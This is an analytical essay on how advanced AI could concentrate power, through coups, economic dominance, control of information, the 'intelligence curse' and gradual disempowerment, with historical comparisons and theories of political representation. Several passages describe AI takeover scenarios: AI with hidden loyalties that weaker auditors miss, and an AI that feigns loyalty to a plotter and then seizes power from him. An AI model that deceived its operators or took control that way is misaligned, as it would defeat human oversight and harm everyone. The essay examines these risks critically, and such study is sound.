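A successful coup gives someone control of one country but leaves other countries, companies and institutions outside their control. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing problems, examines how a small group could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar, one of Forethought's three researchers, also wrote this analysis, so agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

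Besides the coup, she describes two other routes to power. The first is economic. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A company that could do work on that scale with AI would not have to persuade so many people that the work was worth doing, and it might grow until governments could no longer restrain it. No company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income. But if a company produced 1% of the world's output and doubled in size every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would match the rest of the world combined after about seven years and produce 99% of everything after about 14.

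The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on extreme assumptions. The company would have to keep its monopoly for all those years while buying land, energy and chips from people it was about to overtake. Governments that could tax it or break it up would have to do neither. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes to power it describes "quite speculative". In another of these routes, the leader in AI might claim resources in outer space before anyone else could get there.

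The second addition is control over what people can find out, which matters because people can refuse to take part in something only if they know what it is. This control doesn't require arresting anyone. In an invented scenario, the leading company, Apex AI, provides most of the advice that citizens, journalists and officials rely on. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, official models predict that doing so would lead to economic collapse and Chinese dominance. Citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger, and the assistants, which Apex or the rival built, tell them it serves the national interest.

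Companies might bias their assistants deliberately or simply fail to check for bias. Secrecy and the speed of events could have a similar effect, since people cannot oppose a change they learn about after it has happened. Hadshar says that researchers have studied this route less than the other two, and that people may be harder to manipulate than the scenario assumes. The route still matters, because a remedy that relies on voters or employees objecting requires them to have a source of information the company doesn't control.

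### States that no longer need their citizens

Power could also shift to a few people without anyone plotting to seize it. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, compares AI to oil in a *rentier state*, a country that gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. Such a government earns little by educating its citizens and can often get away with ignoring them. The essays predict that governments and companies whose money comes from AI will likewise lose their economic reason to invest in people. They call this loss of incentive the *intelligence curse*.

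AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem worse. Oil runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, whereas sufficiently advanced AI and robots might do all of that. The essays suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

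The history of oil states supports only part of this prediction. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was still ruled by the autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear from his subjects. Threats of revolt pushed some Gulf monarchs to build welfare states.

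Norway escaped for a different reason: it had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and working courts before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whom the essays also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and Europe. But according to the essays, few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, and freedom has been declining worldwide.

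Voters can also matter to governments without being productive. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. If elections continue to decide who governs, people who have lost their jobs to AI could vote themselves a share of the proceeds. But elections only decide who governs if the loser leaves office, and the loser leaves partly because soldiers and officials won't help him stay. Omani welfare depended on a credible threat of revolt, which AI-run surveillance and policing might remove. The intelligence curse is therefore much more worrying if the argument about coups is also right.

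*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from governments to the economy and culture. It argues that people keep these systems roughly in line with their interests in two ways. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other, which is easy to overlook, is that the systems depend on human work and thought. An economy that pays workers about 60% of its income will make many of the things that workers want to buy. If AI does the work instead, that money goes elsewhere, and the economy may make fewer of those things.

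In the case of the state, they look at three kinds of dependence:

- Governments need taxpayers, and so have a reason to keep them productive.
- Governments need soldiers and police, who may disobey or let a revolt succeed.
- Governments need people to write, interpret and enforce the law, and those people use their own judgement.

AI could weaken all three while elections carried on as before. Each step might also look like an improvement, with less crime and better public services.

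Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy part of society tries to correct an unhealthy one, it can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it relieves poverty but makes citizens depend on a government they used to support. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits, and none of this requires anyone to want power over everyone else.

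The idea that people could lose power to AI systems fits awkwardly with the complaint that a few AI leaders have too much of it. In the extreme version, politicians and executives lose control of decisions along with the public, and nobody is left in charge. Kulveit and colleagues say that the debate usually concerns AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and they ask readers to consider that power might pass to the AI systems instead. Even a chief executive could lose power if competition forced him to follow his AI's advice on everything. In a milder version, the owners of AI keep control of it and would probably be among the few people with any influence left.

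The most direct reply to this literature is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main actor and society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but he thinks they leave out feedback that would slow things down, as people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

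This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it offers less reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that whoever holds back will lose to a competitor who doesn't. A strike or a new law could break that pattern, but only while governments and companies still need the people behind it. Resistance may also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and Forethought cites research linking social upheaval to coups and to elected leaders dismantling the checks on their own power.

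### Does one company have to be far ahead?

How much a large lead in AI matters depends on the route to power. A president could buy openly loyal robots from five equally good companies. The intelligence curse could also happen without a single leading project, and its proponents expect several powerful companies and states to coexist. A large lead matters most for exclusive access, but it also helps with hidden loyalties, since an auditor with weaker AI may fail to find what stronger AI has concealed. Forethought says the risk is much higher if there is only one leading project, but still serious if there are several.

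The evidence from 2026 fits a close race between a few rich companies better than it fits one company being far ahead. Anthropic's lead in June looked fragile, outsiders had open-weight models, and OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. A company with a large lead would have little reason to worry about that, though OpenAI also had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. None of this directly measures the gap between the companies' best internal systems, which they don't have to release.

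By April 2025, three companies had at some point held first place on a difficult test of scientific knowledge, according to Forethought. Forethought cites this as evidence of how concentrated the industry is, but the same result also means that the lead had changed hands. It still expects fewer competitors in future, partly because each new generation of AI costs more to train and partly because governments may merge projects for security.

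Its main reason for expecting a large lead is that AI may take over AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead when this happens, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time its nearest rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, but it is still three months behind, and three months now represents much more progress. A close race in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the race would stay close once AI takes over the research.

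Progress might not accelerate like that. If AI systems only made human researchers more productive, the company would still employ people who could notice a plot, refuse to help or leave for a rival. The systems would have to replace most of the researchers, and their work would have to speed up everything that progress depends on. *The Intelligence Curse* gives reasons to doubt the second condition. AI learns quickly where it has plenty of data or can practise easily on a computer, but other research may go more slowly, and changing the physical world requires building robots. *The Intelligence Curse* therefore predicts that the first company to automate its research would not automatically get an enormous lead. 80,000 Hours likewise accepts that the feedback may be weak and leave no company with a lasting advantage.

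If several companies have similarly capable AI, rivals and defenders can use the same tools as someone plotting to seize power. One company's AI might inspect another's for hidden loyalties, and the army might use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before anybody else does. Competition offers this advantage only if defenders get the tools in time and have the authority to use them. A parliamentary committee using last year's model would struggle to check a president using this year's. Rivals may also prefer to share power among themselves, which would still leave a few people in control of everyone else.

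### Would armies and courts really depend on AI?

Most routes to a coup require an army that has handed much of its fighting to machines. Forethought expects generals to be cautious about this, but thinks fear of falling behind another country will override their caution. That forecast is as much about politics as technology, and generals have an obvious reason to resist machines that would let a president do without them. In one route that avoids this obstacle, a company builds robot factories for ordinary business, then converts them to weapons production when the government tries to break it up. But this requires an even greater advance in AI and robotics, and a government that fails to ask what the factories can make.

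Partial automation may weaken the safeguard of human refusal well before anyone can stage a coup with machines alone. In the example at the start, reducing the number of people needed from 100 to 30 raised the chance that nobody would refuse from 0.6% to 21%.

*The Intelligence Curse*, which otherwise shares much of Forethought's outlook, questions whether AI armies would necessarily make coups easier. A plotter would need fewer people to cooperate, but engineers can program machines to limit who may give which orders, while human armies rely largely on custom. A robot that needs several officials' approval to act might be harder to subvert than a battalion loyal to its colonel. This protection would depend on whether armies adopted such limits and who could change them.

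Courts have never had soldiers of their own. A judge can rule that a president must leave office, but someone else has to remove him. It therefore matters more whether the people who enforce rulings depend on AI than whether the judges do. Judges who relied on AI to interpret the law might reason badly or defer to whoever built the system, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law could become too complicated for people to follow. But a court of wise human judges would be almost as helpless if the police and the army were machines that obeyed the president.

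### How likely is any of this?

Historical evidence supports the premises that rulers need cooperation and that governments often neglect people they don't depend on. Experiments have provided evidence that an AI system can hide its aims. It is conjecture that AI will replace soldiers and researchers, that one group will get far ahead, and that institutions will fail to adapt. Forethought and 80,000 Hours support these conjectures with scenarios, which help show how events could fit together. But a vivid scenario can easily seem more probable than it is, because every added detail also has to happen.

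Neither work gives a number for the chance of a takeover. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but thinks countermeasures could make it very low. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning, but "far from guaranteed". Both judgements are based on careful thought about the mechanisms, and there are no past AI-enabled coups to check them against.

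The available forecasts concern an earlier step, the automation of human work. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Neither date is a good basis for a precise forecast of a coup.

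A plotter would also have to trust his AI. If he suspected that it had aims of its own, he might not dare to give it control of an army, and 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason power might stay distributed. Forethought points out that an AI could instead fool him by pretending to be loyal, help him seize power, and then take it from him. Better methods for making AI do what its operators want would protect everyone against that outcome, but they would also remove one of the plotter's reasons to hesitate.

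## What do earlier technologies show about private control?

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so we have to look to older technologies for evidence about whether the public can regain control of a technology held by a few people. American railways and the Bell telephone company were private businesses that governments slowly learned to regulate. Nuclear technology began under government control and moved partly into private hands, while the first genetic engineers wrote their own rules.

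### Railways: the clocks and the rates

Angelo opens his report on Amodei's discomfort with the railway companies that created North America's time zones in 1883. He writes that giants like Cornelius Vanderbilt could "literally control time itself". But Vanderbilt had died in 1877, and the companies had less control over time than Angelo claims.

Towns used to set their clocks by the sun, and each railway ran on the time of a city along its line. William F. Allen, secretary of the General Time Convention, an association of railway companies, proposed five zones an hour apart. *Whose Time is it Anyway?* (Milliken, 2024) reports that most of the railway officials voted for his plan on 11 October 1883, and that the companies changed their clocks at noon on 18 November.

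Milliken presents the change mainly as a cure for confusing timetables. But the historian Bartky argues in *The Adoption of Standard Time* (1989) that the railways didn't need it, since each company could schedule its trains by any single clock. Scientists wanted uniform time, and they were winning over Congress. Allen urged the companies to "settle this question among ourselves" rather than leave it to state legislatures. Bartky believes that the companies kept the federal government out of civil timekeeping for more than 30 years by acting first.

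The railroads could set their own clocks but had no authority over public ones. New York's mayor ordered the city's clocks to conform, while the US Attorney General ruled that federal clocks could not change without the approval of Congress, according to American Heritage. History Matters' *The Times Reports on "the Day of Two Noons"* records that Chicago refused at first and that citizens were still challenging standard time in court in 1915. In Bangor, Maine, the mayor vetoed the change twice and promised to arrest anyone who altered the public clocks, but two of the four were in churches, which switched anyway, according to Bangor Daily News (2023). Bartky finds that people accepted the new time where it moved their clocks by a few minutes, as in most large cities, and blocked it where the shift was large. Congress wrote the zones into law in 1918.

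Towns could keep their own time, and some did, but their residents still had to catch trains that ran on the railroads' time. A company that sets a standard can have this kind of power over people who never agreed to the standard.

The railways' control over rates mattered more than their control over clocks, because a farmer with only one railway nearby had to pay whatever it charged. Congress had also helped fund the transcontinental line, so critics could argue the companies owed the public something in return. Higdon makes a similar argument about today's technology companies in *The CEO and the Spy*, since Cold War military spending paid for the early internet and satellite positioning.

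In the 1870s, Midwestern states began to set maximum rates. The Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1877. In a case about grain warehouses, it reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control of it. On this view, owners don't have to be elected and they keep their property, but they can't set all the terms.

In 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating railroad journeys that crossed their borders, so only Congress could regulate them. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887, after considering more than 150 bills in nearly 20 years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The Act required reasonable rates and banned secret discounts for favoured customers. It also created a five-member commission that could call witnesses and obtain companies' documents, according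 to the Center for the Study of Federalism. But in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set rates, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway managers wanted federal regulation because it would protect them from price wars and state regulation. Other historians think he exaggerated. If he was even partly right, a company's request for regulation is weak evidence that the resulting rules will restrain it. The same applies to the AI leaders who ask for federal rules today.

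### Bell's regulated monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell's control of the telephone began with a patent the government granted him in 1876. After his main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies started up, and by 1907 they had close to half of the country's telephones. AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, bought up rivals and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Under pressure from the Justice Department, it promised in December 1913 to connect them and to stop buying competitors without approval. Its president, Theodore Vail, had argued that one company should run the whole network under public regulation, and over the next two decades that largely happened.

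Regulators watched AT&T's prices, but the company still made many other decisions itself. It barred customers from attaching equipment it hadn't supplied, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission in 1948. The commission sided with AT&T, but a court overruled the commission in 1956 and customers could use the device.

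The government brought two large antitrust cases against AT&T. The first, filed in 1949, ended in a 1956 decree that left the company intact but kept it out of most other businesses and made it license its existing patents free of charge. In a 2020 study, the economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that the decree increased innovation in other industries, but they found no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. The second case, filed in 1974, led to a settlement in 1982, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984.

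Judged only by its results, Bell's monopoly might seem to have served the public well. The company's laboratories invented the transistor, and by 1980 more than nine in ten American households had a telephone.

Louis Brandeis would have rejected that test. He was a lawyer who fought a large railway merger in New England and joined the Supreme Court in 1916. In *Other People's Money* (1914), he argued that a few bankers controlled much of American industry by investing the public's savings and sitting on the boards of companies that did business with one another. He applied the objection to domination to business in 1915, when he told a federal commission that a giant corporation can become a state within the state, and that absolute rule is still absolute when it is benevolent. Google's ties to Anthropic, as part-owner, supplier and rival, resemble the overlapping interests he criticised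 among bankers.

Brandeis wanted companies to stay small. Telephones are a difficult case for this view because a network is worth more when everybody is on it, and advanced AI may be another because it is expensive to train. But the connection rule of 1913 and the patent licences of 1956 show that a government can make a large company share its network and patents without breaking it up.

### Nuclear technology after 1945

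Governments, not private owners, have always controlled the atomic bomb. The US government built it under wartime powers, in such secrecy that most of Congress knew nothing about it and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. That July, about 70 scientists on the project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender after the terms were made public, but the petition had no effect. The men who decided to use the bomb were elected or answered to someone who was, but voters couldn't object because they didn't know it existed.

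After the war, many of the scientists lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy. They mostly succeeded. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to a commission of five civilians. It also made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies still did much of the work under contract, but they had no say over whether anyone used the weapons. DuPont had built the reactors that made plutonium, and AT&T ran a weapons laboratory, Sandia, from 1949 to 1993.

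The US government loosened its ownership of nuclear technology once it had commercial uses. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and in 1957 it limited their liability for accidents, since few would invest otherwise. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics said it put promotion ahead of regulation, and in 1974 Congress voted to split the two jobs between separate agencies.

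In his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies need a particular kind of authority to work. One example was the atomic bomb, which he said is so dangerous that it requires a strict chain of command. In other cases, he said, designers build a political choice into something they could have designed differently. His famous example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later replied that the rules already banned buses from those roads.

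Winner's distinction is useful even if he was wrong about the bridges. Bell's ban on attachments was a choice that the company defended as a technical necessity. AI leaders who keep their models closed for safety are in effect saying that advanced AI, like the atomic bomb, needs tight control. Open-weight developers have shown that today's AI can work without it. That doesn't make open release wise, but it means that a company makes a political choice whether it keeps a model closed or releases one that nobody can recall.

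### What if Boeing had owned the bomb?

In autumn 2026 several critics compared AI companies to private owners of nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to take over the companies. In a New York Times column that RealClearPolitics lists under 22 November (*At the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men*, 2026), David French asks readers to imagine the start of the Cold War with the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing and two other companies in total control of the nuclear arsenal. In DT Next's copy of the column, he says that even the builders of the bomb had no authority to unleash it, but that Elon Musk and his peers have that authority over AI.

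The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is fair about the scale of the possible harm, at least if the leaders' own warnings are right, and about how few people decide. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) likens the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might eventually harm millions, to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. But her example makes the bomb a poor model of democratic control, because voters choose the president but nobody else has to agree to the launch. Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

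French spends much of his column on the executives' erratic behaviour. This makes the image more alarming but weakens his argument, because a reader might conclude that the arsenal would be safe with a kinder chief executive. French's own principle, that the governed must choose who governs them, would also rule out a kind chief executive.

The analogy fails because AI would cause harm differently. A bomb does its damage when someone launches it, but most of the harm Gibbons describes would come when other people misuse a model after a company releases it. The same model might help one customer attack a power grid and a million others write software. A government can forbid all private use of a bomb and lose almost nothing, but if it banned private AI, it would lose many of the technology's benefits.

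AI also has several makers. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, judged in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. The United States could not put all AI under one commission, as it could with the world's atomic bombs in 1946, because some of the leading companies are Chinese and people can copy open-weight models almost for free. Advanced chips are more like uranium, since few companies can make them and inspectors could count them.

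Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that people exaggerate many of the differences between the nuclear and AI arms races. One difference it says they often cite is the private profit motive, which seems important for control. The government was the only customer for bombs, so it could dictate to the companies that made them. An AI company with millions of customers depends less on the government, so it can argue with it.

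Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company, and that he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. The United States proposed something more ambitious in 1946, an international authority over atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, the talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. A group of democracies might agree more easily, but it would leave out China.

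### Scientists as rulers: Wells and Asilomar

H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a nuclear war ends when a world government takes charge without asking anyone. The novel's King Egbert says that "the governed will show their consent by silence". According to *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024), Wells thought the ordinary man a fool in public affairs and hoped that a scientifically educated elite would rule better.

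Malik thinks AI companies have revived this idea. He uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that only a select few should control it, free from democratic pressure. His evidence includes an early email in which Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. OpenAI later said it kept details of its models secret to stop malicious people from using them.

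Malik also argued that the danger was mostly imaginary, because the AI of March 2024 had a negligible understanding of the world. That claim looks wrong now, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, since a real danger can still be a convenient excuse. The danger of nuclear weapons was real, and officials also used it as an excuse for secrecy. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any document about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, even though no enemy could have used those papers to build a bomb.

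But fear of a technology can also bring the public into decisions about it, as it eventually did with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, in case they created dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to risk, with sealed laboratories for the more dangerous work and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab.

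The scientists had no power to enforce the Asilomar recommendations, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded much of the research, did. Its guidelines of June 1976 made the recommendations conditions of funding, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. The meeting had also covered only laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, most of whom were not scientists. After months of hearings the board largely agreed with the experts, where Wells would have expected panic. It recommended letting the work go ahead with some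 extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the city made its rules law for everyone, including companies.

Asilomar is the most favorable precedent for AI leaders who want to write their own rules. But unlike Anthropic, Berg and his colleagues had no products to sell when they stopped work, and most of them depended on a public agency for money.

### Who could contest the decisions?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology doesn't automatically make most people better off. Who gains depends on whether it creates a need for workers or merely replaces them, and on whether those workers can challenge the direction it takes. In early industrial Britain, they say, output rose for decades while most workers' wages barely rose. Pay improved after new industries needed more labour and workers gained unions and the vote. Historians still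 dispute how long wages stagnated, and the effect of unions is hard to separate from that of growing demand for labour.

The four cases fit the argument fairly well. Midwestern farmers could vote for the legislatures that capped railway rates, and Cambridge residents had a city council that would listen to them. People living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, which began in 1951, had far less influence over a secretive federal programme. Congress did not vote to compensate them until 1990.

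These four famous American cases show that a government can restrain the private owner of an essential technology without owning the technology itself. They can't establish a general rule, because historians write about them partly because the rules eventually changed, and a technology whose owners quietly kept control would be easier to overlook. The cases are also much weaker evidence about timing. Congress considered bills for nearly 20 years before it passed a weak railway law, and AI may change too quickly for such a slow response.

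The railways also depended on income from carrying grain for the farmers who wanted to restrain them. If AI one day replaces most human work, people who object to what its owners do may have less bargaining power than those farmers did.

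## Can AI leaders speak for society if nobody chose them?

In 1902 George Baer, who ran the Philadelphia and Reading Railway and the coal mines it controlled, refused to bargain with striking miners. Without asking the workers, he assured a stranger who had written to him that their interests were safe with the Christian men to whom God had given control of the country's property.

AI leaders tend to deny that they can speak for society. Sam Altman told heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026 that technologists know a lot about AI but "don't have any special wisdom about humanity", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Any judgement about whether they can speak for society has to start with what they have claimed.

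### From company missions to "Team Humanity"

A *representative claim* is a statement or act by which someone presents themselves as standing for a group. People can describe society, predict what will happen to it, advise its decision-makers, or try to do it some good without making such a claim. Only someone who speaks in society's name, by telling others what it wants or agrees to, is fully claiming to represent it.

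Company missions are mostly promises to do good, and a company can make such a promise without claiming that society chose it. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told a Senate committee that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", and that it exists to make sure AGI benefits everyone. Anthropic's founding documents commit it to developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When Elon Musk founded xAI, he said its aim was to understand the universe, which includes no particular promise to humanity, but that doesn't reduce his power over the company.

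Beyond setting out a mission, OpenAI's charter said, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a line that Euronews (2026) contrasts with the company's newer principles. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. That means acting for people rather than speaking for them, but by using the word, OpenAI claimed the standing of a role that someone else normally has to grant. A client can dismiss her lawyer, and the beneficiaries of a trust can sue the trustee. Humanity can do neither, although state attorneys general can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose.

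Anthropic calls its founders "stewards of our mission", and that mission is to benefit humanity. It is therefore presenting them as the right people to look after a purpose that concerns everyone, as well as to run the company, but it doesn't claim that everyone agreed to this.

Altman usually describes society as the decision-maker. In 2023, an ABC interviewer asked him who should set limits on ChatGPT, and he answered, "Society should." When she asked how, he imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a document that companies would follow. Louise Liebeskind recounts the exchange in *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, published in The New Atlantis. Altman said who should decide without claiming to know what they would say.

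AI leaders' claim to speak for society came closest to a slogan in September 2026, when Altman wrote that OpenAI is "unapologetically on Team Humanity", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. Taken literally, the phrase declares loyalty to humanity, which doesn't require a right to lead it. But in the same statement Altman took a position on how fast AI should develop, writing that pacing development did not mean stopping it and that progress would continue to be rapid. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, has nearly the same name and asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". These positions conflict, so at most one of them can reflect what humanity wants.

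The word "we" causes similar trouble. Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'* quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that month that "we feel" both AI's tremendous potential and an understandable anxiety. He might have meant OpenAI, the industry or everyone alive. A headline in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) has him saying that "we" should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI, although "we" falls outside the quotation marks. If "we" means all of us, someone who says this comes close to consenting on other people's behalf.

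There are few clear cases of an AI leader speaking in society's name, and many unclear ones. The philosopher Linda Alcoff's "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991) may help explain why. She argued that speaking about people and speaking for them are hard to separate, because anyone who speaks for others has to describe their situation, and anyone who describes it may be shaping how listeners treat them. If she's right, sorting statements this way helps identify what someone has claimed, but it can't settle what effect the words had.

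### What turns a speaker into a representative?

Most modern discussion begins with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). On one old view, which she traces to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is anyone whom others have authorised to act for them. On another, a representative is someone who must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin thought both views describe the formalities at the start or end of representation and leave out what the representative does in between. An elected member who ignores her voters for five years has their authorisation and will face them at the next election, but it is odd to say she has been representing them.

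Pitkin defines political representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Someone who does what is good for people while treating them as incapable of judging for themselves is taking care of them, as a parent does with a baby, rather than representing them. The represented must be able to act and have opinions of their own, and a representative who keeps going against their wishes owes them a good explanation. Baer was not responsive in this way, whether or not he acted in people's interest. An AI company could likewise cure diseases for everyone on earth without representing anyone in Pitkin's sense.

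Her account fits elected legislatures best. Michael Saward, a political theorist, wanted to make sense of people like the singer Bono, who once said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, that they hadn't asked him to, and that he hoped they were glad. In "The Representative Claim" (2006), Saward proposed that we study representation as something people assert and others accept or refuse. He divided a claim into parts:

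- a *maker*, who puts the claim forward
- a *subject*, the person or thing that is supposed to do the representing
- an *object*, the picture of the group that the claim offers
- a *referent*, the actual people behind the picture
- an *audience*, who receive the claim.

If we read "Team Humanity" as a representative claim, Altman is the maker and OpenAI the subject. The object is a humanity that wants AI to serve people and to progress rapidly but carefully. The referent is about eight billion people, many of whom want something else. The audience includes customers, regulators and rival companies. Saward's separation of object from referent explains how two campaigns can both invoke humanity and ask for different things. Each campaign has its own description of humanity, which the people described haven't seen. Altman once suggested that AI could interview everyone for a couple of hours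 about their values and work out a consensus, according to Fortune (2024). This would make the description more accurate, but the company that built the interviewer would still control how people's answers were turned into that description.

In Saward's later work, a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the people it concerns accept it over time, under conditions that let them judge freely. This standard is less demanding than an election, and critics may reasonably worry that a charming celebrity could meet it. But it requires some sign of acceptance, so King Egbert's theory that the governed consent by silence would not meet it.

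Laura Montanaro defends unelected representatives more directly in a 2012 article and in *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), whose title resembles a question Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei. She argues that self-appointed representatives can be good for democracy when they speak for people whom a decision affects but elections leave out, such as foreigners harmed by another country's policy. Those people can authorise a speaker by joining, signing or marching, and can hold her to account by criticising her or leaving. Montanaro's main worry is that this power may belong to people other than those being represented. A charity that depends on donors in London, for example, may listen to them more closely than to the villagers it speaks for. AI companies have a similar problem, because customers and investors can put pressure on them by leaving, but a translator who has lost her work to their product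 cannot.

Wendy Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* (2024) that someone becomes an *informal political representative* when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group, even if they never sought the role and don't know they have it. One of her examples is Martin Luther King, who spoke for Black residents of Montgomery during the bus boycott although they had not chosen him in any public election. Salkin thinks such people acquire duties because an audience's belief gives them power over how others see and treat the group. On her account, an AI leader could become a representative of society because ministers and journalists treat him as one, even if he avoids saying "we" on society's behalf.

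Of the five, Alcoff is the most suspicious of speaking for others. She argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether people believe them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often made things worse for them. She describes Anne Cameron, a white Canadian writer who told stories in the voices of Native women. At a 1988 book fair in Montreal, Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books, though well meant, were taking space from theirs. Cameron agreed to. But Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, since some would then have nobody to speak for them.

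### A test in five questions

Pitkin and Saward disagree about whether acceptance can do the work of authorisation, and no list of questions will settle that. Still, the theories overlap enough to provide a usable test for anyone who seems to be speaking for others:

1. Who is the constituency, meaning the people the speaker is supposed to represent?
2. Did they authorise the speaker beforehand, or have they accepted the speaker since?
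3. Can they reject the speaker, and would it make any difference?
4. Does the speaker's own interest conflict with theirs?
5. Does the speaking crowd out others, particularly members of the group itself?

Whether a speaker has standing to represent people depends partly on whether those people have authorised, accepted or rejected the speaker. Having a conflict of interest or crowding out rivals affects how far listeners should rely on the speaker and whom else they should hear, but it doesn't remove standing. Elected politicians, for example, often have conflicts of interest and keep their standing.

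### The Security Council briefing

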